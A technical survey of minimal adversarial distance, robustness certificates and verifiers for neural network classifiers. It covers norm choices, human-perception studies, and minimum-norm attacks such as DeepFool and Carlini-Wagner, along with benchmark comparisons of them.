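# Minimal Adversarial Distance and Robustness Certificates for Large Neural Networks

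## What minimal adversarial distance is and what counts as a certificate

The minimal adversarial distance of an input is the size of the smallest change to that input that makes a classifier give a different answer. A network that labels a photograph "bus" might keep that label until every pixel has shifted by a tenth of the brightness range, or it might change the label after a shift too small to see. A robustness certificate is a proof that an input's minimal adversarial distance is at least a stated size.

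A proof is useful because tests cover only the cases somebody thought to run and give no information about perturbations outside them. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks built to be certifiable, makes this point about perception systems in vehicles and medical imaging.

### Scores, margins and adversarial examples

A classifier takes a list of numbers x as input. For MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, the list holds 784 pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1. The network computes one score per class from x and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero because two classes tie.

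The network passes its input through layers of neurons to compute the scores. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and usually applies an activation function. The most common activation in this field is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no ReLU switches between these two states, the network is a linear function of its input. The network is therefore piecewise linear, with a bend wherever a ReLU switches.

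To get from margin to distance, one also has to know how fast the scores can change as the input changes. A large margin alone does not mean that the boundary is far away, because multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the margin by 100 without moving the boundary.

Two groups came to this problem independently in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) studied detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013. Their attacker lowers the detector's score as far as possible while staying within a fixed maximum distance of the original file. They did not look for the smallest change, because a file that only just crosses the boundary is easy to stop by slightly adjusting the detection threshold.

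In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change r, measured by Euclidean length, that makes a network give the image x + r a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They called the resulting images adversarial examples. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square) made the network misclassify every training image. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, so testing a network with random noise gives very little information about how close the nearest adversarial example is.

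Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, then made the distance itself the thing to measure. In the notation used from here on,

r*(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x),

where f(x) is the classifier's answer, δ is the change, and ‖δ‖ is its size in a stated norm. (Bastani and colleagues write an infimum in place of the minimum, which covers the case where the answer changes only just beyond the boundary.) The norm is a choice. Theirs was ℓ∞, the largest change to any single value.

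Definitions differ in two details, which can make published distances hard to compare. Some, including the one in *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), count any prediction other than the *true* label as a success. An input that the classifier already gets wrong then has distance zero. For a correctly classified input, the distance is the same as when success means changing the classifier's original prediction. Some definitions also require x + δ to be a valid image, with pixels between 0 and 1. This leaves fewer candidates, so it can raise the minimal distance but never lower it.

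### One example against a proof

Suppose someone finds a change to x of size 0.042 that alters the network's answer. Then r*(x) is at most 0.042, and anyone can confirm this by running the network once on the changed input. Every adversarial example gives an upper bound on the distance, whether it was found by an algorithm or by accident.

A lower bound of 0.03 on the distance means that no change smaller than 0.03 alters the answer. This covers far more inputs than anyone could ever run, so proving it requires an argument about all of them at once. A certificate is a lower bound on r*(x) that comes with such an argument.

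Even a good upper bound from an attack does not establish a safe radius. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) compared attack distances with true minima on an MNIST network of fewer than 100 hidden neurons, small enough for an exact solver. The solver took adversarial examples from one of the strongest attacks of the time and looked for closer ones. It finished on 38 of 90 cases in the ℓ∞ norm. On those, the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the true average was 0.038, so the attack was within about 12% on average. But in many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's distance, because following the gradient had led the attack to a local minimum. In those cases, the attack's distance would have been wrong as a safe radius. An attack's output doesn't show which images have closer adversarial examples, or whether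 the attack has found the exact minimum.

An attack that finds nothing doesn't prove that a network is robust, because the search may have missed a perturbation that exists. For this reason, the textbook definition in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires a certification method to prove its bound without relying on any attack's success or failure. Bastani and colleagues showed how attack results can mislead. They retrained a network on adversarial examples from one algorithm, and it looked more robust than before when they measured it with that same algorithm, but not when they used their own, more accurate search.

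Some methods estimate a lower bound on the minimal adversarial distance without proving it. The best known is CLEVER, a score that samples gradients around the input and extrapolates to the steepest. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), several of whom had helped invent CLEVER, state in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that it does not provide a certificate. The estimate may well be close to the true distance, but it can also exceed it, in which case it is not a lower bound.

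A certificate can be valid but useless, since zero is a lower bound on every distance. Szegedy and colleagues already had a method that gives a bound slightly above zero. They bounded the factor by which each layer can magnify a change (its Lipschitz constant) and multiplied these bounds to get one for the whole network. For the eight main layers of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, the bounds range from 2.75 to 11 and their product is about 790,000. If the normalization layers are ignored, a 10-point lead in the scores would then certify a Euclidean radius of roughly 0.000009. They noted that large bounds on magnification do not show that adversarial examples exist nearby, although small bounds guarantee that none do.

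### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's answer is constant within radius ε of an input. It takes the network, the input and ε, and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown" in the scheme of *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

A verifier is sound if it never declares an input robust when it is not. Every certificate requires soundness, but soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether an input is robust. *SoK* (2020), a systematization of work on certified robustness, explains that if a complete verifier fails to verify an input, an adversarial example exists within the radius. If the verifier is incomplete, the input may be vulnerable, or the method may be too imprecise to prove that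 it is robust.

An incomplete verifier may return "violated" when the property holds, because it checks a set larger than the network's possible outputs, and the extra part may cross the boundary. A "violated" result should therefore count as "unknown" unless it comes with a concrete adversarial input. A run of a complete verifier is also inconclusive if it hits its time limit, because completeness guarantees an answer only when the algorithm finishes.

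A verifier checks robustness at a given radius, so calling it repeatedly at different radii can bound the minimal adversarial distance. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) did this on a grid of 200 radii in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. If the verifier proves robustness at 0.003 and finds an adversarial example at 0.005, the distance lies between the two, and 0.003 is the certificate. If calls at radii in between time out, the proof remains valid but the interval stays wide.

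A certificate covers the stability of the model's answer. Brau and colleagues point out that when a model is confidently wrong at x, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. The usual summary figure is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified at the stated radius.

### From distances to accuracy at a fixed radius

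Most published results do not report distances. They report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that stay correctly classified under every change up to some radius ε. The two are close relatives. With distances measured against the true label, Scionis and colleagues write robust accuracy at ε as the share of inputs whose minimal distance exceeds ε:

ρ(ε) = share of inputs with r*(x) > ε.

Robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy at ε = 0 and falls as ε grows. If a classifier has 95% accuracy at zero, 60% at 0.1 and 40% at 0.2, then 5% of all inputs are misclassified and have distance zero, 35% have distances above zero and up to 0.1, and another 20% have distances between 0.1 and 0.2. Dividing the curve by its starting height gives the share of correctly classified inputs whose distance exceeds each radius, which describes their whole distribution of distances. *Adversarial Robustness Curves*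 (2019) proposed plotting this function in place of single values. Once the distances are known, drawing the curve takes little extra computation. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains how to do this for attacks that seek the smallest change, by sorting the distances and sweeping a threshold across them.

A single point on the curve does not determine the distances. *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) gives an example with two models tested at the same radius. Both score 0%, although on every input the first withstands all changes up to just below that radius and the second fails under the slightest change.

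With real models, the choice of radius can change which one ranks as more robust. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked several networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, a network trained on adversarial examples had an error rate of 38%, compared with 43% for one trained with a provable bound on its loss. At 4/255, the adversarially trained network did worse, with 68% errors compared with 57%. Published CIFAR-10 tests typically use radii up to 10/255, a range that includes both of these. Scionis and colleagues (2026) found that changing the radius moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in an ℓ2 ranking.

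The attack-based curves in these comparisons also overestimate robust accuracy, since each attack returns an upper bound on the minimal distance. Certified accuracy underestimates it. At any radius, on the same test inputs and in the same norm, certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The other common summary is the mean distance over the test inputs. It doesn't require choosing a radius, and it would distinguish Siedel's two models. If misclassified inputs count as zero, the mean equals the area under the robust accuracy curve, so very different curves can have the same mean. A model with every distance at 0.1 has the same mean as one with half its distances at 0.001 and half at 0.199, though the second has almost no robustness on half its inputs.

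Skew makes this worse. Bosman and colleagues measured distances for 12 MNIST networks and found that 11 of the distributions were consistent with a log-normal, which has many small values and a long tail of large ones. In a log-normal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, a few very robust inputs pull the mean up to about 1.65 times the median, and some 69% of inputs fall below the mean. Bastani and colleagues had earlier proposed two figures that avoid part of this problem. They count how often the distance falls below a chosen ε, which gives the share of inputs at risk, and average the distance over those inputs to measure how badly exposed they are.

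### The linear case

For one family of classifiers none of the difficulty arises. Let the score be g(x) = w·x + b, with one class where g is positive and the other where it is negative. A change δ shifts the score by w·δ, and to reach the boundary this shift has to cancel g(x). Hölder's inequality limits how much a change of given size can do: |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖∗ ‖δ‖, where ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm of w. For changes measured in ℓ∞ the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, for ℓ2 it is the Euclidean length again, and for ℓ1 it is the largest absolute weight. Some δ always attains the limit, so

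r*(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖∗.

If a linear classifier has weights w = (3, 4) and gives x a score of 2, the distance from x to the decision boundary is 2/7 ≈ 0.29 in ℓ∞, 2/5 = 0.4 in ℓ2 and 2/4 = 0.5 in ℓ1. In ℓ2, the nearest boundary point is the foot of the perpendicular from x. *DeepFool* (2015), an attack that treats a network as linear at each step, starts from this ℓ2 formula. With more than two classes, the same formula is applied to the difference between the predicted class's score and each rival's, and the smallest result is the distance.

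For a linear classifier, the upper and lower bounds meet. The inequality proves that no smaller perturbation works, and the δ that attains it gives the adversarial example x + δ. If x + δ must also be a legal image, the formula is still a valid lower bound. Brau and colleagues use linear classifiers to separate robustness from ease of certification, which people often confuse. A linear model with small margins is trivial to certify but easy to fool, while a network after heavy training may be hard to fool even though there is no way to prove it.

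### A small network to keep in view

The smallest step beyond the linear case is a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- g = 1 − h1 − h2

The answer is class A when g is positive and class B otherwise. At the input (0, 0) both ReLUs output 0, so g = 1 and the answer is A.

At (0, 1), h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and g = 0, and the answer is B. This point is an adversarial example at ℓ∞ distance 1, which is a correct upper bound on the minimal distance. A better search would try (0.5, 0), where h1 and h2 are both 0.5 and g is again 0, and would lower the bound to 0.5. A search along negative x1 with x2 = 0 would never find an adversarial example, because both ReLUs stay at zero. The true minimal ℓ∞ distance is 0.5. The two trial points show only that it is no larger than 0.5, and proving that it is no smaller takes an exact method.

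On a network of this size, we can compute the exact distance, find the nearest adversarial example, prove that no closer one exists and, over a set of inputs, obtain the full distribution of distances. Bosman and colleagues obtained nearly as much for their 12 MNIST networks, with distances resolved to the spacing of their grid. On convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and for traffic signs, they found complete verification too computationally demanding to give dependable distributions, and they note that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art networks, which can have billions of parameters. Anyone who can run a network, whatever its size, can find an upper bound. The open questions are whether a large network can still have a proved lower bound, how far below the true distance that bound falls, and what one has to change about the network to get it.

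## Choosing the norm and the radius

A minimal adversarial distance is hard to interpret without the norm and the scale of the inputs. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines a threat model as a function that assigns a size to every change and a threshold up to which changes are permitted. The function is enough to measure a distance, but a robustness claim also needs the threshold. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out that without a stated threat model, either no experiment could contradict such a claim or a trivial one would.

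### What each norm permits

Each pixel of a colour image has three values (red, green and blue), scaled here to between 0 and 1. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels per value, so the smallest step, one grey level, is 1/255.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, an attacker can change every value in the image, but none by more than the radius. The result is usually a faint pattern over the whole picture. Under an ℓ0 limit, the attacker can change only a set number of values (or pixels), but can switch each from black to white. An ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes and an ℓ2 limit caps their Euclidean length, so in both cases the attacker can spread the change over many values or concentrate it in a few.

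An ℓ0 attacker also chooses which pixels to change, and that choice makes ℓ0 hard to certify. A 224 × 224 image has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that looks similar but is much easier, because it fixes the pixels at random beforehand. It tests VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and allows between one pixel and the whole image to change. The best tool proved all 18 properties, but a proof for one preselected pixel does not cover the other 50,175.

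ℓ∞ became the most common choice partly because of how cameras work. According to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), its early users reasoned that digital sensors ignore changes smaller than their rounding step. The paper calls this "a reasonable but arbitrary choice", since people also notice how many pixels have changed.

### Converting between norms

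For an image with n values, every change δ satisfies

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖2 ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞.

The left inequality becomes an equality when only one value changes, and the right one does when all values change by the same amount. These two cases differ greatly when n is large.

A 224 × 224 colour image has n = 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 perturbation spread evenly over the image changes each value by the radius divided by √n, or about 388. At 36/255 (about 0.141), a common radius for ℓ2 certificates, that change is 0.09 of a grey level, which rounding would remove when the image is saved. An attacker who has to submit an ordinary image file can instead shift 1,296 values, under 1% of the total, by one grey level each (since √1296 = 36), or shift a single value by 36 levels. A radius of 1 allows a change of about two thirds of a grey level in every value, or a change from 0 to 1 in a single value.

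The same radius is more demanding on a smaller image. A 32 × 32 colour image, as in CIFAR-10, has 3,072 values, so a radius of 36/255 allows 42% of them to change by one grey level each.

It is easy to make mistakes when converting a certificate from one norm to another. On a 32 × 32 colour image, an ℓ∞ certificate at 2/255 gives an ℓ2 certificate at only 2/255, or about 0.008, because a slightly longer ℓ2 change can fall entirely on one value and break the ℓ∞ limit. The ℓ∞ certificate does cover some changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.43, three times 36/255, but not all changes of that length. In the other direction, an ℓ2 certificate at 36/255 gives an ℓ∞ certificate at only 0.65/255. That is less than one grey level, so the ℓ∞ guarantee covers no other image that an 8-bit image file could store. Someone who needs a guarantee in a particular norm therefore usually has to prove it in that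 norm.

These conversions are worst cases, and the true distances in different norms can be much closer together. In the two-input network of the previous section, the distance from (0, 0) is 0.5 in ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, because the nearest adversarial example changes only x1.

### A ceiling from the data

Some radii are too large for any classifier to be robust at. Suppose a classifier correctly labels two images of different classes. Its prediction must change somewhere on the straight line between them, so the minimal adversarial distances of the two images add up to at most the distance between them. We can compute this upper bound from the data before training a network.

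Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, measured distances between MNIST digits of different classes, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. The closest pair in ℓ1 was a 7 and a 9, with an ℓ2 distance of 3.21 and an ℓ∞ distance of 0.996. If a classifier labels both images correctly, its minimal adversarial ℓ2 distance is at most 1.61 for at least one of them. The adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues found on MNIST had an average ℓ2 distance of about 1.6 from the original images. For the same 7 and 9, the ℓ∞ limit is much looser, at almost 0.5.

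Goodfellow used these measurements to argue against ℓ2. Some digits of a different class were closer to an image than a noisy copy of it was under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, but not under ℓ∞. This is a point in favour of ℓ∞ if the norm is meant to identify which unlabelled images should share a label with a known one.

### Nearness and what people see

A norm would match human perception if images within the radius looked alike and images outside it looked different. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that neither condition has to hold, and both have simple counterexamples.

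Rotating or shifting an image slightly makes a change that people barely notice but that lies far outside any usual ball. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) measures two such cases on 32 × 32 images. In both, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, the ℓ2 distance was at least 15.83, and the ℓ∞ distance was at least 0.87. An ℓ2 certificate at radius 36/255 would have to grow more than a hundredfold to reach them. The gap matters in practice because networks hardened against ℓ∞ changes still fail on small rotations and translations, as *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes.

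Sharif and colleagues looked for the opposite failure in online studies where 399 participants named the digit or object in each image. One group saw the original images, another saw images altered to fool a network, and a third saw images altered by about the same amount to fool people as well.

| Norm and dataset | Size of change | Accuracy on originals | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
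| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ0, MNIST | 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The ℓ0 result is the most striking, because editing a few well-chosen pixels by hand turned one digit into another. The other two rows use large radii. An ℓ2 distance of 6 is over 40 times 36/255, and an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 is almost 13 times 2/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that fooling people may be impossible at lower thresholds. So the study is good evidence against large balls and weak evidence against small ones. The problem with rotations affects both.

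Replacing the norm with a perceptual measure has not solved this. Structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure of image quality with a maximum of 1, gave only 0.36 for a horse and the same horse slightly rotated, but 0.95 for two portraits with different people's faces.

### When a larger radius demands wrong answers

Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change to an image x that changes its *true* class. If a classifier is right at x and its minimal adversarial distance r*(x) is greater than ε*(x), it must misclassify the changed image, and increasing r*(x) further leads to more errors.

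*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that an existing network had been certified at a radius large enough to change which digit people see. Its developers had proved that it kept the correct label on 87% of MNIST test images under every ℓ∞ change up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues altered images within that radius to look like a different digit, then asked 40 people to label them. An automated search guided by real images of other digits changed the human label on 37 of 100 images, and editing by hand changed it on 88% of 50 images.

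The certified network gave the original test label on 96 of the 100 automated images, roughly in line with its proof, but agreed with the human labels on only 63. On the images edited by hand, it agreed with the human labels 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof was correct, but the radius was too large because it included images that people labeled differently from the originals.

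A radius of 0.4 is too large even though the 7 and the 9 above are almost 1 apart. With a budget of 0.4, an attacker can dim a white stroke to 0.6 and brighten the black background to 0.4, then draw a different digit using the greys in between. A person sees the new digit, but a network that checks whether each pixel is above 0.5 still classifies the image as the old one and counts as very robust. So the ceiling from the data can rule out a radius but can't show that it is safe. Even at 0.3, hand editing changed the human label in 26% of cases.

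The radii commonly used on photographs are much further from this problem. Tramèr and colleagues turned a goldfinch into a pineapple in a photograph from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with an ℓ2 change of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. They also cite work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. A radius of 2/255 is far smaller, though an image whose object covers only a few pixels could have a much smaller ε*(x) than other images.

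A better distance function would remove the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as classifying the images. If every image were closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, a program could classify perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

### Is robustness in a small ball still necessary?

The usual defence of norm balls is that they set a minimum requirement. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that a model for security-critical use should at least withstand small ℓp changes. If a classifier classifies a road sign differently after every pixel changes by one grey level, something is wrong with it, even if nobody would attack it that way. A norm ball also has an exact definition that a verifier can use, unlike "changes a person wouldn't notice".

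This argument is sound as long as the radius is below ε*(x) for every input it is applied to. It therefore supports 2/255 on CIFAR-10 but fails for 0.4 on MNIST. It also shows the weakness of using one radius for every image and direction. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions* criticises this practice and proposes a measure of perturbation size that depends on both the image and the direction.

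It is harder to tell whether a network can meet the minimum without getting worse elsewhere. Tramèr and colleagues found that even MNIST networks trained to resist only ℓ∞ changes below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did on images whose true digit had changed. Those images lay at 0.3 or 0.4, outside the ball the networks were trained on, so they would not have contradicted a certificate at 0.1, but they showed that the training had side effects beyond its radius. Adding rotated and shifted images to the training data reduced the problem, but the networks trained for large radii still did worse than the undefended one.

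### Which attackers stay inside the ball

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked what real attackers can and can't do. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop it or film it off a television, as long as the fight stays watchable. People trying to get past a face-recognition blacklist can wear any disguise that looks normal to the guards. A spammer can draw an image from scratch, as long as it carries the advertisement. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its camera. None of these attackers has to stay close to a given starting image.

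A norm ball most closely matches an attacker who is given a random image and must change it so subtly that nobody could notice. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system facing such an attacker and found no compelling example. They point out that an attacker in the popular scenario, where a stop sign is altered to confuse self-driving cars, could more easily knock the sign over, which always works.

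They also tried a less restricted attack on the strongest MNIST defence of the time, which nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. Their attack could freely change background pixels, but not the digit or its immediate surroundings, and it reduced accuracy to 0%. Drawing a random line across the image also worked, after a median of six tries, without any knowledge of the network.

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence which raises the error rate on unaltered images should be presumed to make a system less secure, since an attacker can submit ordinary images until one fails. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with this conclusion. In his view, security depends on how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error, which the number of errors on an ordinary test set doesn't measure. The trade-off then depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison reproduced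 in the paper, a defended network was worth its loss of ordinary accuracy only if attackers using the specified method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

Gilmer's objection is strongest against using a norm ball to describe an attacker, and much weaker against using one to measure a classifier's stability, which doesn't require an attacker. Someone choosing a radius should know which of these purposes it serves.

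### Sets built from real transformations

A verifier needs an exact description of the set of permitted inputs, but the set does not have to be a ball around an image. Two benchmarks at VNN-COMP 2026 start from real-world changes instead.

MetaRoom tests indoor object recognition when the camera moves. For each movement, it records every pixel's lowest and highest values, and the verifier must cover all images within those limits. The best tools proved 93 of 100 properties and found counterexamples to 6. A proof therefore covers the real movement, but a counterexample might be an image that no camera position produces, because the limits treat pixels as independent when they actually change together. The movements are also very small, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

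The other benchmark handles slanted handwriting by placing a generative network in front of an MNIST classifier. The generator takes a digit and a few numbers that control the slant, and the verifier checks every image the generator can make as those numbers vary within a ball. Six tools settled all 72 properties, proving 64 of them. The guarantees cover only images the generator can make, and it may not produce every slant that people write.

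Balls around known images also miss most new ones, according to *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022). Adversarial examples typically lie closer to a training image than ordinary test images do, so any ball small enough to certify is too small to reach the test images. On MNIST, certified ℓ∞ balls around the training images covered 0% of the test set. The paper proposes certifying activation patterns instead. An activation pattern consists of one set of neurons that are on and another set that are off for most images of a class. If a verifier proves that every input with the pattern gets the same label, the proof applies to new images as well, and one pattern covered up to 84% of the test images. The disadvantage is that the network itself defines the set of certified inputs, so nobody can tell which changes to an image are safe without running the network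 on the changed image.

People who use ordinary certificates avoid the coverage problem by computing a new certificate for each input as it arrives, so speed is important.

### Text and language models

A character or word is either the same or different, so it cannot be changed by 0.01 the way a pixel value can.

Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Over short distances, brute force can provide a certificate. A string of 100 lowercase letters has 2,500 neighbours that differ in one letter, and running the classifier on all of them proves whether any changes the answer. Allowing two replacements raises the number to about 3.1 million. Edit distance also fails in the same two ways as image norms. Adding "not" to "this dose is safe" is a single edit that reverses the meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may differ in every word.

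Word substitution restricts the attacker to a list of approved synonyms for each word. If the list is good, this prevents most changes of meaning. A sentence of 20 words with five synonyms each has about 3.7 quadrillion versions, so a proof has to bound them all together. A certificate for this set does not cover reordered sentences, added words or typing errors. Choosing the list also requires judgement because, as Geng and colleagues note, it is hard to say formally whether two sentences that differ by one synonym should count as the same.

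Another approach works in embedding space, where a language model represents words or sentences as lists of numbers that a verifier can treat like pixels. The safeNLP benchmark at VNN-COMP 2026 does this for recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine and for recognising medical queries that a chatbot should handle with care. For each relevant sentence, its designers generated variants with altered characters, altered words or new phrasing. They used an existing language model to convert all of them to points in a 30-dimensional space and drew the smallest box around those points. The verifier must prove that a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons gives the right label everywhere in the box.

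Ladner and colleagues report that the two best tools settled all 1,080 properties within the limit of 20 seconds each. They proved 418 and found violations in the other 662 (61%), even though the designers had trained the classifiers to resist attacks inside such boxes. Verifying a network of this size is therefore no longer difficult, but it is less clear what the results mean for text. A violation is a point in the box that gets the wrong label, and there may be no sentence that produces that point. A proof covers the generated variants, but a new paraphrase could fall outside the box. The verification also leaves out the language model that computes the embeddings, which is by far the larger part of the system.

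*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further and includes the language model itself. It examines small neighbourhoods in embedding space for BERT-tiny, a text classifier with 4.4 million parameters, and GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million. For GPT-2, the method checks whether the predicted next word, out of a vocabulary of 50,257, stays the same throughout the neighbourhood. At a radius of 0.002, it confirmed this for 20 of 50 inputs.

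To reach that figure, the method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 gave 54%, but some of the answers were unsound. With a factor of 2, random sampling and attacks found no unsound results in 450 tests. This is evidence for the factor but not proof, so the results for GPT-2 are estimates, not certificates. The radius is also hard to interpret in terms of text, because the neighbourhood contains no changed word unless another word's embedding lies within 0.002 of the original.

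## Estimating the distance with attacks and sampling

Attacks and sampling methods work on networks of any size because they only need to run the network and, usually, compute its gradient (how fast a score changes as each pixel changes). Attacks give upper bounds on the minimal adversarial distance, while sampling gives estimates that are easy to mistake for certificates.

A fixed-budget attack searches for a misclassified input within a given radius of the original. The standard one, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a small step that raises the network's loss, a measure of how wrong the answer is. If a step leaves the ball of that radius, PGD moves the point back to the edge. Nothing in this procedure favours small changes, so PGD often ends at the edge even when a much closer adversarial example exists. AutoAttack, the basis of the widely used public ranking RobustBench,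 runs four attacks in sequence with preset settings. It also tests one radius at a time and, as Scionis and colleagues point out, returns no minimal distance for individual images.

One can measure a distance with a fixed-budget attack by rerunning it at a smaller radius after each success and a larger one after each failure, then keeping the smallest radius at which it succeeded.

### Attacks that minimise the change

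Minimum-norm attacks search for the nearest adversarial example directly. DeepFool does this by pretending that the network is linear:

1. For each rival class, compute the predicted class's lead over it and the gradient of that lead.
2. Divide the lead by the length of the gradient, as in the ℓ2 formula for linear classifiers, to estimate the distance to the boundary with that rival.
3. Step to the nearest of these estimated boundaries.
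4. If the answer has not changed, repeat from the new point.

This usually takes about three rounds, or about 60 passes through a network with ten classes. The two-input network from the first section shows how DeepFool can overestimate the distance. At (0, 0.2), only the first ReLU is on. The score is 0.8 and falls fastest in the direction (1, 1), at a rate of √2, so DeepFool steps 0.8/√2 ≈ 0.57 to (0.4, 0.6). The score there is zero, the answer is B, and the search stops. But the boundary point (0.5, 0.2) is only 0.5 away. On the way there, the second ReLU turns on and the score starts to fall twice as fast, which can't be seen from the gradient at the starting point.

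Carlini and Wagner's attack replaces the hard requirement that the answer must change with a penalty. It minimises

‖δ‖ + c · max(0, margin at x + δ),

where the margin is the original class's score minus the highest rival score, so the penalty disappears once the answer changes. The weight c decides which term wins. For the linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and score 2, each unit of ℓ2 length lowers the score by at most 5. Moving is therefore worthwhile only if 5c is greater than 1. Below c = 0.2 the best δ is zero, and above it the best δ reaches the boundary at distance 0.4. In a real network, this threshold is unknown and differs between images. If c is too small, the attack fails, and if it is much too large, the size of the change hardly matters to the optimiser. The attack therefore searches over c, lowering it after a success and raising it after a failure, with a full optimisation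 each time.

This search takes a lot of computation but finds much closer examples. In *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) ran a version with up to 10,000 steps for each value of c, halving the range of c 12 times. DeepFool's average ℓ2 distance was 20% larger than theirs on traffic signs and 47% larger on CIFAR-10.

Fast minimum-norm attacks avoid the search over c by adjusting a radius during a single run. After each gradient step, they move the point back to within the current radius. If the point is adversarial, they shrink the radius below the best distance so far, and otherwise they expand it. They use only the gradient's direction, so very small gradients don't slow them down. DDN is an early ℓ2 attack of this type, and FMN extends the idea to other norms. Scionis and colleagues (2026) applied the same radius rule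 to APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, and took the first radius from the linear estimate that DeepFool uses.

### How far attacks fall short of the best known

Each new attack tends to beat its predecessors in its inventors' own tests. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions, on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It scored each attack against the smallest distance any of them found for each image. The score ranges from 0%, for an attack that finds nothing within the radius at which the combined attacks fool every image, to 100%, for one that matches the smallest distance on every image.

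No attack reached 100%. On CIFAR-10, the best scores were 98.4% in ℓ0, 97.6% in ℓ∞, 93.2% in ℓ1 and 92.9% in ℓ2. The Foolbox library's implementation of DeepFool scored only 40.6% in ℓ2 and 46.8% in ℓ∞.

An attack that scores 93% can overestimate the distances by more than 7%. Suppose a network classifies every image correctly, the combined attacks need an average distance of 0.3, and the most robust image needs a distance of 1. An attack with an average distance of 0.349 then scores (1 − 0.349)/(1 − 0.3) = 93%, although its average is 16% too large.

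Differences between implementations of the same attack were often larger than differences between attacks. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ1, the original code for APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) scored 26%. ART used five random starts by default where the original used one, so it ran out of passes before it could try smaller radii. On ImageNet in ℓ2, the original code scored 36.2%, while the version in another library, AdvLib, used a different loss function and scored 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues also found bugs, including a version of DeepFool that crashes on certain labels.

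Early stopping can also weaken an attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), a follow-up, warns that VFGA, an ℓ0 attack that is fast because it stops early, performs much worse on more complex models. In the original benchmark, its success rate dropped from 94% on CIFAR-10 to 64% on ImageNet, even with no limit on the size of the change.

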